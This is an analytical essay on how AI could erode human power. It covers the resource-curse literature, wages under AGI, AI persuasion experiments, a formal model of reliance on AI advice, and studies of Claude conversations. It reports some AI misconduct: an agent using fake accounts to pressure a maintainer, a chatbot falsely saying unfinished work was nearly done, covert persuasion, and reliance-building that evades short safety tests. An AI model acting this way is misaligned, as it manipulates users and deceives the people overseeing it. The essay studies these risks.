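Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on payments for a resource instead of taxes on its people. Many such countries suffer from a "resource curse": they grow slowly, stay poor or remain dictatorships despite their resource wealth. Drago and Laine expect a similar "intelligence curse," in which governments and companies that earn their money from AI lose the incentive to invest in people. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine write that the curse is taking hold when other countries' budgets start to look like these.

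One comparison in their essay, taken from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, supports both sides of the question. Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both very poor in the 1970s. From 1995 to 2014, each was ruled by a single autocrat and earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Oman expanded its public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

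So a government can live on oil and still look after its people. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt. The threat of revolt gave Omanis leverage that did not depend on their taxes. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that it would carry over to AI, because a ruler with automated surveillance and cheap armed drones would have less to fear. They add that a ruler who gives way under threat can always go back to repression.

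Two countries prove little, but *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Ross found that states more dependent on oil exports scored lower on a 0-to-10 scale of democracy five years later, after allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic they already were. Dependence as high as that of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This difference is the most relevant result for AI, because farming employs many people and an oil field employs few.

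Ross also tested whether oil harms democracy because governments no longer have to tax people. If so, accounting for taxes should shrink the effect of oil. It shrank by 17%, so the lack of taxation seems to explain a modest part of the effect. Even that part is hard to apply to AI, because Ross counted taxes on company profits together with taxes on people. In his statistics, a government living entirely on taxes from AI companies would look the same as one that taxes its citizens.

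A footnote in the same study reports a bigger problem, which is that oil no longer had a clear effect when Ross compared each country only with its own past. Perhaps oil states were undemocratic for some older reason, such as their colonial history. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tested this possibility with records going back to 1800 for 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Democracy fell as resource income rose in eight countries, the two rose together in 19, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26, so Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

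In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and objected that comparing a country only with its own past is misleading when the whole world is changing. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but states without oil became much more so. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil turned into democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. Andersen and Ross think this gap opened because governments began to take more of the oil profits. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or made the companies accept better contracts, and so gained an income that did not depend on their citizens.

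Their analysis found a real but fairly small effect. In one version, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years. Dating the change to 1984 instead of 1980 increased the estimated drop to 4.7 points.

Other researchers doubt that oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that any curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may even have helped new democracies survive elsewhere. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, see ordinary politics continuing in Guyana, which recently discovered a great deal of oil, but with more money at stake.

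The most useful study for rich democracies, *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019), compared 12 countries that had an oil shock with weighted averages of similar countries that had not. In most cases oil harmed democracy in the long run, but it did not do so in countries that were already very democratic. By 2013, in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross had narrowed his own claim about democracy to the claim that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. There is decent evidence that oil money keeps some dictators in power but only weak evidence that it brings down established democracies, which counts against a simple version of the intelligence curse.

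### Where oil and AI differ

Norway is the usual example of good institutions withstanding resource wealth. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service long before it found oil. But if oil supplies 30% of its revenue, most of the revenue comes from elsewhere, and Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, build and police. The same is true to a lesser degree of Saudi Arabia. No oil state has been able to do without people, so even if oil does no harm, that would not tell us what happens when AI replaces soldiers and clerks as well as taxpayers. Oil also runs out or loses its value, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries. AI does not run out, so it would give them less reason to do so.

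On the other hand, oil is often discovered in countries with weak courts and no experience of elections, whereas AI companies have grown up largely in countries with stronger courts and established elections. Oil money can also go straight to a ruler through a national oil company, while a legislature has to approve a tax on private AI companies, at least at first.

AI also differs from oil in location. Oil companies had to bargain with whichever government had the oil. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that AI companies instead present themselves as bringing a resource that any country can grow, which can hide what they take out. If the profits go abroad, the host government is like an oil state before the 1970s. It has no windfall to free it from depending on its citizens, and may have very little money at all.

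*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models that case. A foreign company runs a country's AI, charges local firms a tax-deductible licence fee, and books the profit abroad. With no special tax, 13.1% of the country's output leaves each year and the government collects nothing from the sectors that own the machines. The company also reinvests its profits, so foreigners end up owning 69% of the country's capital. An ordinary corporate tax and a rule requiring more of the computers to be inside the country both have almost no effect on this. A levy on AI revenue raises the most money, while a tax on the fees as they leave the country limits foreign ownership the most.

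These results come from a simulation, and different assumptions would change them. But they show why a government might solve its income problem and still end up needing foreigners' goodwill more than its voters' approval. It could collect a large levy every year while foreigners bought up the economy.

### Whether human work would keep a price

All this assumes that people's work loses most of its value. Many economists doubt that it will, often citing comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade if each does what it is relatively best at, even when one of them is better at everything. For example, an AI agent and a person might each have an hour to spend on either of two jobs.

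| Output in one hour | Advertisements drafted | Complaints settled |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The agent is far better than the person at both settling complaints and writing drafts. But the agent could write ten drafts in the time it takes to settle one complaint, whereas the person could write only half a draft in the time they take to settle one. If the person spends five hours settling ten complaints, the agent has a free hour to write 100 more drafts. The person would have written only five drafts in those five hours, so the company gains 95 drafts and has a reason to employ the person.

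The same example shows how little the company might pay. The person settles a fifth as many complaints an hour as the agent, so an hour of the person's work is worth at most a fifth of what an hour of the agent's time costs. At $200 an hour for the agent, the company would pay the person up to $40. At $10 an hour it would pay up to $2. A person who needs $80 a day to live and works eight hours must earn $10 an hour, so pay falls below the cost of living once the agent costs less than $50 an hour. In general, this happens when

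(human output per hour ÷ AI output per hour) × cost of an AI hour < hourly cost of living.

At $2 an hour, the person still has a comparative advantage in handling complaints and the trade still benefits both sides, but the person cannot live on that wage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* (AGI here means AI that can do all the work people do) illustrates this with horses. People still keep them, mostly for pleasure, but far fewer than before the car.

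The example suggests that much depends on whether AI stays expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of performance on maths, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that pace, the agent's hour would go from $200 to $50 in under seven months. Computing power could still be scarce for a time. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million of the most advanced agents at once. That is few compared with the world's billions of workers, though the chips could run billions of cheaper models.

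In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models where this leads if computing power keeps growing. Like the company in the example, employers in his model never pay more than it would cost to do the same work by computer. Some jobs, such as hospitality and live performance, may be left to people because the economy can grow without more of that work, but the same limit applies to their wages.

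Restrepo proves that, within the model, workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could move to a zone without AI, work as they used to, and produce more than they were adding to the AI economy. No such improvement is possible in an efficient economy, so total pay cannot have fallen. Individual workers can still lose a great deal, especially if software improves in sudden jumps.

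The proof requires that nothing except people and computing power is scarce. Workers who set up a zone without AI would need land and energy, and might have to outbid AI companies for them. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is built on this exception. It uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology (A), labour (L), capital (K) and land (W). With invented exponents, it might read

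Y = A × L⁰·⁶ × K⁰·³ × W⁰·¹.

If AI multiplied the supply of labour and capital by 1,000 while land and technology stayed the same, the wage, which equals what one more worker adds to output, would fall by half. The rent on land would rise 500-fold. Someone might get by on half pay, but not if growing food had become hundreds of times more expensive. Doubling the level of technology, A, would restore wages in this case, but the essay argues that physical limits must eventually slow technological progress. It puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century. Restrepo thinks the danger is smaller because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy.

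History so far supports the optimists. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* observes that new kinds of human work seem to have appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones. Restrepo and Epoch AI don't dispute that record, but their argument is about machines that could do the new work too.

Restrepo's model is optimistic about workers' income, but it implies that a general strike would achieve almost nothing. Total pay stays up, and workers are better paid than any in history, but pay's share of the economy falls towards zero. Once computers have 99 times the capacity needed to replace everybody's work, pay is at most 1% of all income, and output would fall by no more than 1% if everyone stopped working. Restrepo notes that "we would not be missed" in such a world, whereas today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working.

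### Living as owners

People without leverage might still be safe if they owned enough. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. Norway does something similar with oil. Its national investment fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and a 3% return would give every Norwegian about $9,000 a year.

Property rights already protect many people whose work nobody needs. Courts will make a company pay a retired shareholder her dividend even if she is too frail and forgetful for any employer to hire. One good explanation is that the law protects everyone by the same rules, so a government that cancelled her shares would frighten every other shareholder, including the big investors it relied on for taxes. Judges and officials also follow the law out of habit and conviction, and voters would punish a government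 that robbed pensioners.

The reply is that property rights depend on people enforcing them, and those people need a reason to continue. In the early 1960s, for example, foreign oil companies had favourable contracts, long experience and control of world shipping. By the end of the 1970s, governments had repeatedly renegotiated the contracts in their own favour, and almost every oil exporter in the developing world had seized the companies' assets. The exporting countries could reject the old terms because oil had become scarcer and they had begun to act together. The comparison is imperfect because the companies were foreign and had no votes, but they had much more power than a pensioner whose savings are in an index fund.

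Governments could also reduce the value of people's property without seizing it, through new taxes, fees or rules that let a company issue shares until the old ones were worth little. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that became part of The Intelligence Curse, stresses that capital includes factories and data centres as well as money. A shareholder has a claim on a company's data centre, but whoever runs the data centre decides what happens there until a court steps in.

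AI might make property safer. Automated courts and police could apply the law exactly as written, whether or not the owners had anything to offer in return. But someone would need the power to amend that law. Owners would be well protected if this power stayed with an elected legislature that voters could remove in practice. If it passed to a few officials or companies, the same systems would enforce their new rules just as exactly.

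It also matters who holds the shares in AI companies. A government that depends on taxes from these companies has to listen to whoever controls them, so citizens would regain some of the leverage they lost as workers if they controlled the companies. A national fund pays citizens an income but doesn't give them this leverage, because the state manages the shares and citizens depend on it for the money. Shares that citizens held and voted themselves would give them more leverage, provided that millions of small owners could agree on how to vote.

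### Jobs and pay so far

The US figures that Thompson cited for May 2026 show that the labour market has not yet collapsed or come close to it. But they are weak evidence about the coming years, because even dramatic changes could start slowly.

Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* gives an idea of how slowly this could happen. In its most extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, and pay in jobs that consist mainly of thinking is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI. That gap grows by about 3% a year over four years. Office workers who would otherwise have had 3% rises would get none, which could look like ordinary wage stagnation. Pay in other occupations would grow faster than without AI, so the change might not be visible in average pay at all. In the modest scenario, the differences are small even in 2030. Today's employment figures are consistent with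 both scenarios.

The labour share shows how much of the economy's income workers receive, but it doesn't measure their leverage. Dockworkers earn a tiny part of the value of the goods they handle, yet they can stop a country's trade. Pay and leverage match only in an economy like Restrepo's, where machines are available to take over every job. The labour share could therefore fall a long way before workers lost their bargaining power. It could also stay high for a while after they had lost it, if employers were slow to use the machines they had.

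Delegation inside companies is even harder to see. Epoch AI's estimate of how many agents the world's chips could run gives a rough upper limit on it, but companies could use all of those agents to draft emails and leave the important decisions to managers. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and how much money the systems spend without supervision. They also propose separating AI's share of GDP from the shares of labour and other capital, since ordinary accounts put a data centre's earnings in the same category as a warehouse's.

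These measures would show how far people had lost their economic roles. To learn whether people had also lost power, researchers would need to follow countries where AI profits replaced taxes on work at different times, and compare whether each government still changed policy after losing a vote, paid for schools and tolerated protest. Andersen and Ross's dispute with Haber and Menaldo suggests that the study would also need to include similar countries without the new revenue and allow several years for an effect. Oil's estimated effect grew almost fivefold when Andersen and Ross looked over five years instead of one. No country's budget has yet changed enough for such a study.

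Strike outcomes could show sooner whether AI is taking away workers' leverage. If it is, unions should win less from strikes in industries where AI can do the work than in those where it can't, even while pay and employment in both still look healthy.

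## Whether persuasion and advice can shift control to AI systems

People could keep their votes, shares and right to strike but still lose influence if AI systems determined how they used these powers. An AI system might change what people believe, for example by arguing a voter out of supporting a new tax. Or people might stop checking its advice, so that a minister signs whatever it recommends without having changed their mind. Researchers have tested persuasion in large experiments, because they can ask for people's opinions before and after a conversation. They know much less about advice, which takes effect over months and leaves less evidence.

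### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI models with that of people who argue professionally or competitively. The researchers analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 online participants. In three of the four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a partner for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI model. They compared the results with those of people who had chatted to ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

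The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. All 56 chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 fundraising or campaigning conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
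|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved opinions by about 13 points, while the best individual human result was about 10. Debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily be chance.

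The AI models won mostly by saying more. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while an AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of such claims closely tracked how far opinions moved. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

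In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, although participants could lose at most £1.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off within five to ten months. AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received a new bonus, neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

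An earlier and larger study also found that information matters most. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from psychology, reframing the issue in moral terms and sympathetic "deep canvassing", did worse than that basic instruction. Giving the model personal details, such as a participant's politics and reasons for holding a view, added less than half a point on average. This small effect is reassuring about tailored propaganda, but an assistant that has talked to someone for years would know far more about them.

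The 2025 study also tested what developers can do to make a model more persuasive. Ten times as much computing in the initial training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with an older version of GPT-4o, by having it generate at least a dozen replies at each turn and sending the one a second model predicted would be most persuasive. The second model was a version of GPT-4o, so the small model did not achieve this alone. But the result suggests that malicious actors could use AI to persuade people even without access to the largest models. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

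Warnings may not protect people much from AI persuasion. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that, in experiments on conspiracy theories, telling participants the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably reduce its persuasive effect. Preventing the AI from using evidence did reduce the effect.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, participants agreed to a conversation about a set topic. In ordinary life, a chatbot trying to change a user's politics would have to wait for the subject to come up or raise it unprompted. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with a chatbot that could return to a subject week after week, much like the persuader Kokotajlo imagined.

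The researchers recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting to know the chatbot. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally. The others used the chatbot without that instruction, and some of them finished with a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

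The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a plan to pay everyone $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point estimate is compatible with no effect, though a more sensitive three-question scale detected a small one.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had heard anything about the subject from it, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of its users. When it brought the subject up, it typically devoted 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who received the covert arguments changed their views about a fifth as much as people in the open conversation.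 People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more arguments but were no more persuaded.

A hidden slant worked better when people had come to discuss the subject. In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media and, for some of them, instructed the chatbot to present social media favourably. Those participants' opinions moved nearly half as far as opinions did in the open conversation about basic income, and more than half of that change remained three weeks later.

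A determined company could do more than the researchers, who used a mild instruction and did not train the model to persuade. On the other hand, the researchers picked a topic on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to use the chatbot often. Users of the covert version found it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it afterwards, though they used it just as much during the experiment.

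### Populations, officials and rival persuaders

To sway a whole population, a company would need people to talk politics with its chatbot, and they seldom do. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in late September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections and voting, and about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation. Outside auditors could also find a hidden political slant, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes.

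A one-point change could still decide a close election, though it is far smaller than the change needed to win over most of a country. If half of all voters used a chatbot slanted toward one of two candidates, and one in a hundred of those users switched to that candidate, the gap between the two would change by one point.

Officials are a more worrying target, partly because only a few of them would have to change their minds. An official who asks an AI model about a bill has already raised the subject, which was the covert chatbot's main obstacle. The side experiment on social media is therefore a better guide to this case than the 1-point result. Knowledge may not protect officials much either. In the contests with human persuaders, AI's lead was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

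However, none of these experiments tested ministers or generals, who hear from colleagues and opponents and have to defend their decisions in public. People whose approval is needed can also refuse, as the software maintainer did in July when an AI agent used fake accounts to apply pressure.

Participants in the experiments also heard only one side. In a real campaign both sides could use AI, and if they had equally good models and equal time, much of the effect might cancel out. A side that relied on human advocates would be at a disadvantage, so both would have a reason to replace them with AI. AI systems could then do most of the arguing, even if opinion ended up roughly where it started.

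Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this would give power to the companies that supply the models, because they could decide which positions a model will argue for. Equal access for everyone else would not remove that power. More hopefully, they also suggest that cheap persuasion could let small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. But if false claims persuade as well as true ones, competition alone gives little reason to expect true claims to win.

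Since most of the effect of one conversation fades within months, anyone who wanted lasting influence would have to keep persuading the same people. An adviser has that opportunity, because people keep coming back for help.

### An adviser that people stop checking

One old proposal for making advanced AI safe is to let it only answer questions, since people are free to ignore an answer. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models what happens if people ignore fewer answers over time. For example, a driver who asks an assistant for directions finds they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later, the driver follows every turn and could not work out the route alone.

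The model follows one quantity, reliance, which is the share of a person's decisions that follow the advice. It is written ε (epsilon). At ε = 0.3, the person follows the advice three times in ten and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After each round of advice, reliance becomes

ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here δ (delta) is the share of existing reliance that fades each round, and η (eta) is how strongly the adviser's messages build new reliance. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. New reliance can come only from the share of decisions the person still makes alone, 1 − ε, so reliance grows more slowly as it rises.

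Suppose that δ is 0.1 and η is 0.2. Someone who starts with no reliance follows the advice in 20% of decisions after one round, 34% after two, 44% after three and 65% after ten. Reliance settles where the gain equals the loss:

0.2(1 − ε) = 0.1ε, so ε = 0.2 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 0.67.

In general, reliance settles at η ÷ (η + δ). If it never faded, it would climb towards 1, and the person would end up following all the advice. If the adviser stopped building reliance, it would halve in about seven rounds.

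Oberman measures a person's power by what they can guarantee themselves whatever the adviser recommends. Suppose each round offers a hard task worth 1 and an easy task worth nothing, and the person would always choose the hard task without advice. At a reliance of 0.67, a bad adviser could steer them to the easy task two times in three, so they can guarantee themselves an average of only 0.33. A good adviser would always recommend the hard task, so they would lose nothing, but their guarantee would still be 0.33 because they could not resist if the advice changed.

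### When building reliance pays

An AI system can build reliance without seeking power. Oberman assumes only that it acts to earn its user's approval. The most helpful answer earns the most approval immediately, and a message that builds dependence earns slightly less. But people who rely on an adviser question it less and rate the same answer more highly. A system that builds reliance therefore gives up a little approval now for a small gain in every later round.

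In Oberman's example, a reliance-building message costs 0.1 of approval and raises reliance from 0 to 0.01. That adds 0.01 to approval in each later round, with no fading. Later rounds also count for less, each worth 95% of the one before. In a session of fifteen rounds, the total gain from such a message in the first round is

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097,

which is just below the cost. A sixteenth round raises the gain to 0.102, and the investment pays. So the best way to earn approval changes between fifteen rounds and sixteen, although the AI system and its reward are exactly the same. A safety test that used only short conversations could miss the behaviour completely.

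If the relationship has no fixed end, building reliance pays when

γ > c ÷ (αη + c(1 − δ)).

The discount factor γ (gamma) is how much a round counts compared with the one before, c is the approval lost by sending a reliance-building message, and α (alpha) is the extra approval from full reliance. In the example, c is 0.1, α is 1, η is 0.01 and δ is 0, so the threshold is about 0.91. At γ = 0.95, the best strategy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice in nearly half of their decisions, and then just give good answers. At γ = 0.99, the best strategy is to keep building reliance until the person follows the advice in about 90% of their decisions.

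With these numbers, if a tenth of reliance faded each round, the threshold would rise to 1 and building reliance would never be worthwhile. The danger therefore depends on how quickly real people regain their independence, which we cannot learn from the model. Oberman calls the equation a caricature and chose the numbers for illustration.

### Which safeguards work

The least useful safeguard in the model is a check at launch that no single answer can influence the user much. Every answer passes because the user hardly relies on the system yet. Answers would still pass the same kind of check later, because it compares each answer's influence with the user's current reliance, which has grown by then.

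A cap on reliance works better if the conversation cannot change it. For example, a hospital might hold reliance to about 0.67 by requiring doctors to diagnose one patient in three without AI. Oberman proves that a cap limits how much of their guarantee people can lose. But the system still has a reason to build reliance up to the cap, and the cap does not reverse what has already happened, such as the sale of a house on bad advice.

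Regular resets remove the incentive to build reliance if they come often enough. In the example, resetting reliance to zero every fifteen rounds means that building it is never worthwhile. But resets don't limit reliance between resets, and a person may keep trusting an adviser after the company has wiped its memory. A cap also blocks good advice along with bad, and resets erase the memory that people often want an assistant to have.

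The model omits some of the most important effects. A driver who never navigates loses the skill, and neither a cap nor a reset restores it. Advice may also change what people want, which Oberman leaves for future work. People also use advice as information. For example, a driver told to make an odd turn might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a different route. The model describes one person with one adviser, so it leaves out second opinions and rival systems. Officials would have to enforce any cap on a whole society's reliance, and they might be taking AI advice themselves.

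### What real conversations contain

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts rarely reveal someone's true values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm. A conversation has this potential if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion, judges whether a user's partner is a bad person, or writes all of a user's romantic messages.

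Claude models read the conversations, which protected users' privacy. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test on conversations that people had also graded, more than 95% of the stronger model's grades were within one level of theirs.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. For example, some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then immediately regretted it. Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

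At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would still be 76,000 conversations. But most of these cases involve private troubles, and it is not obvious how they would reduce anyone's influence over society.

The study also looked for dependence and emotional attachment, which it treats as warning signs rather than harms. The most dependent users asked for guidance on nearly everything, including whether to shower or eat first. Among users with moderate or severe dependence, about a quarter had no working human support. Attached users most often treated Claude as a therapist or a romantic partner. Potential for harm was more common where these signs were stronger, though this doesn't prove that dependence caused it, since people in crisis may be prone to both.

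Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in what people discussed does not fully explain the increase. However, the people who gave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in an AI. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

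The ratings also give some support to Oberman's assumption about approval. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. They approved less often when there were signs they had acted against their own values, probably because many already regretted it. But training does not have to follow these ratings. The researchers tested a model of the kind developers use to score answers during training, and it neither clearly favoured nor clearly discouraged disempowering answers.

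The study covers one company's product, and its authors include Anthropic employees. It examined each conversation separately, so it could not measure whether reliance grew over months, and it could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it. It also defines disempowerment differently from Oberman. Sharma and colleagues do not count people as disempowered if they lose the skill of navigating by the stars once GPS does the job, but in Oberman's model a driver who follows every GPS direction has lost power even if the directions are perfect. People could therefore rely very heavily on AI even if harm is rare in the transcripts.

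### Why people keep coming back

Many heavy users say that AI gives them more control over their lives. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in spring 2025. They collected diaries, interviewed people in person and watched them at home or at work. Participants most often reported feeling more able to shape their lives. A woman in Singapore credited AI with faster promotion and more respect from male colleagues, and a German flight attendant said it had helped her become a DJ.

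These feelings mattered more to people than whether the AI was reliable. An American business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting, she found that it had failed and had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she believed it had helped her escape a religious cult. A medical student who received a made-up figure in investment advice said he had never trusted the system.

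Beacock and colleagues stress that feeling more capable is different from being more capable. They studied only a small group of people who already used AI every day, though most of them were very sceptical about its effects on society. Google, which makes chatbots, employed several of the researchers. But the study is a useful corrective to *Who's in Charge?*, because the researchers asked people about the overall effect of AI on their lives, which transcripts of single conversations cannot show. Some of the gains were surely real, since a person who can finally write a convincing job application has more options.

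The two studies are compatible, since people can become more capable and more reliant at once. Many participants worried about this, and one American noticed he was about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum. People with the least stable lives used AI for the most sensitive matters and reported the largest gains. If reliance feels like growing independence, people will have little reason to limit it.

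The gains were also mostly personal, such as greater confidence at work or at home, which does not amount to influence over humanity's future. Participants reported fewer gains in dealing with large systems and institutions than in other areas, and rarely felt that they had more power over society. A German actor said of AI's effect on the world, "I can't stop it."

In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) proposes teaching people to resist bad advice by letting them experience AI failures in a safe setting, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ. The method has worked against some kinds of misinformation, but Komissarov acknowledges that nobody has tested it on AI advice. The business owner's story suggests that a failure alone may not change someone's habits, although a course could also teach people when to check the AI's advice.

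### From individual reliance to collective control

A small amount of reliance on AI advice can have a large effect on a group's decisions if the members who rely on it use the same adviser. In a parliament of 100 members who vote independently and are each as likely to vote yes as no, if 20 began to follow the same AI recommendation, the recommended side would win a majority about 98% of the time. If those 20 members used 20 unrelated advisers, no single adviser would matter much. Real parliaments vote largely by party, which weakens the effect on most votes, but a few officials can still decide many questions that never reach a vote.

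Sharma and colleagues suggest another way for individual effects to add up. People will probably have to compete with other people who use AI before they have to compete with independent AI agents. If those who let AI make judgments for them outcompete those who don't, more and more work will reflect values that nobody chose, even if each person was free to use AI differently.

Experiments on individuals cannot show whether either of these things is happening. Updates to popular models offer one way to find out, because an update can change the advice millions of people receive on the same day. Researchers could ask the old and new versions the same planning or budget questions and record where the answers differ. They could then check public records to see whether councils that used the model changed their decisions in the same direction, while councils that used other models did not. A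 clear match across many councils would show that one company's update had shifted public decisions without debate.

Showing that an AI's advice changed a council's decisions would prove influence but not a loss of control, since the council might have good reasons to accept better advice. A harder test would be to withdraw the AI for a month and see whether officials could still make decisions and defend them. Elections offer another test. Suppose voters replaced a council because they disliked its housing policy, but the new council kept taking the same AI advice and approving the same kinds of buildings. If this happened in many places, voters would have lost influence even though they could still choose who held office. If new councils usually changed course and could explain why they had overruled the AI, even heavy use of its advice would be compatible with human control.

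## Whether running infrastructure gives AI systems power over people

A town council can stop consulting an AI adviser it dislikes, but it would have a harder time dismissing an AI system that runs the water supply, because the taps might run dry while staff learned to work the pumps. In the MIRI essay and Part II of Christiano's post, this kind of reliance eventually leaves people unable to say no.

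"Control of infrastructure" can refer to at least four situations, and only the fourth gives an AI system power over people. The first is dependence, in which a town could not cope if its water pumps stopped, whoever runs them. The second is operation, in which an AI system decides from hour to hour how much water to pump. The third is intrusion, in which another AI system could break into the water company's computers from outside. The fourth is refusal, in which the AI system running the pumps could stop them or redirect the water against the company's orders, and the company could not overrule it in time.

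| Situation | Evidence that bears on it | Why the next situation does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | What stops during an outage, and for how long | Human staff may be running the pumps |
| Operation | What the AI decides, and who can overrule it | Scheduling pumps takes no skill at hacking |
| Intrusion | Hacking tests and real attacks | Engineers may throw the intruder out or work the pumps by hand |
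| Refusal | A serious attempt to overrule the AI that fails | – |

### What two outages show about dependence

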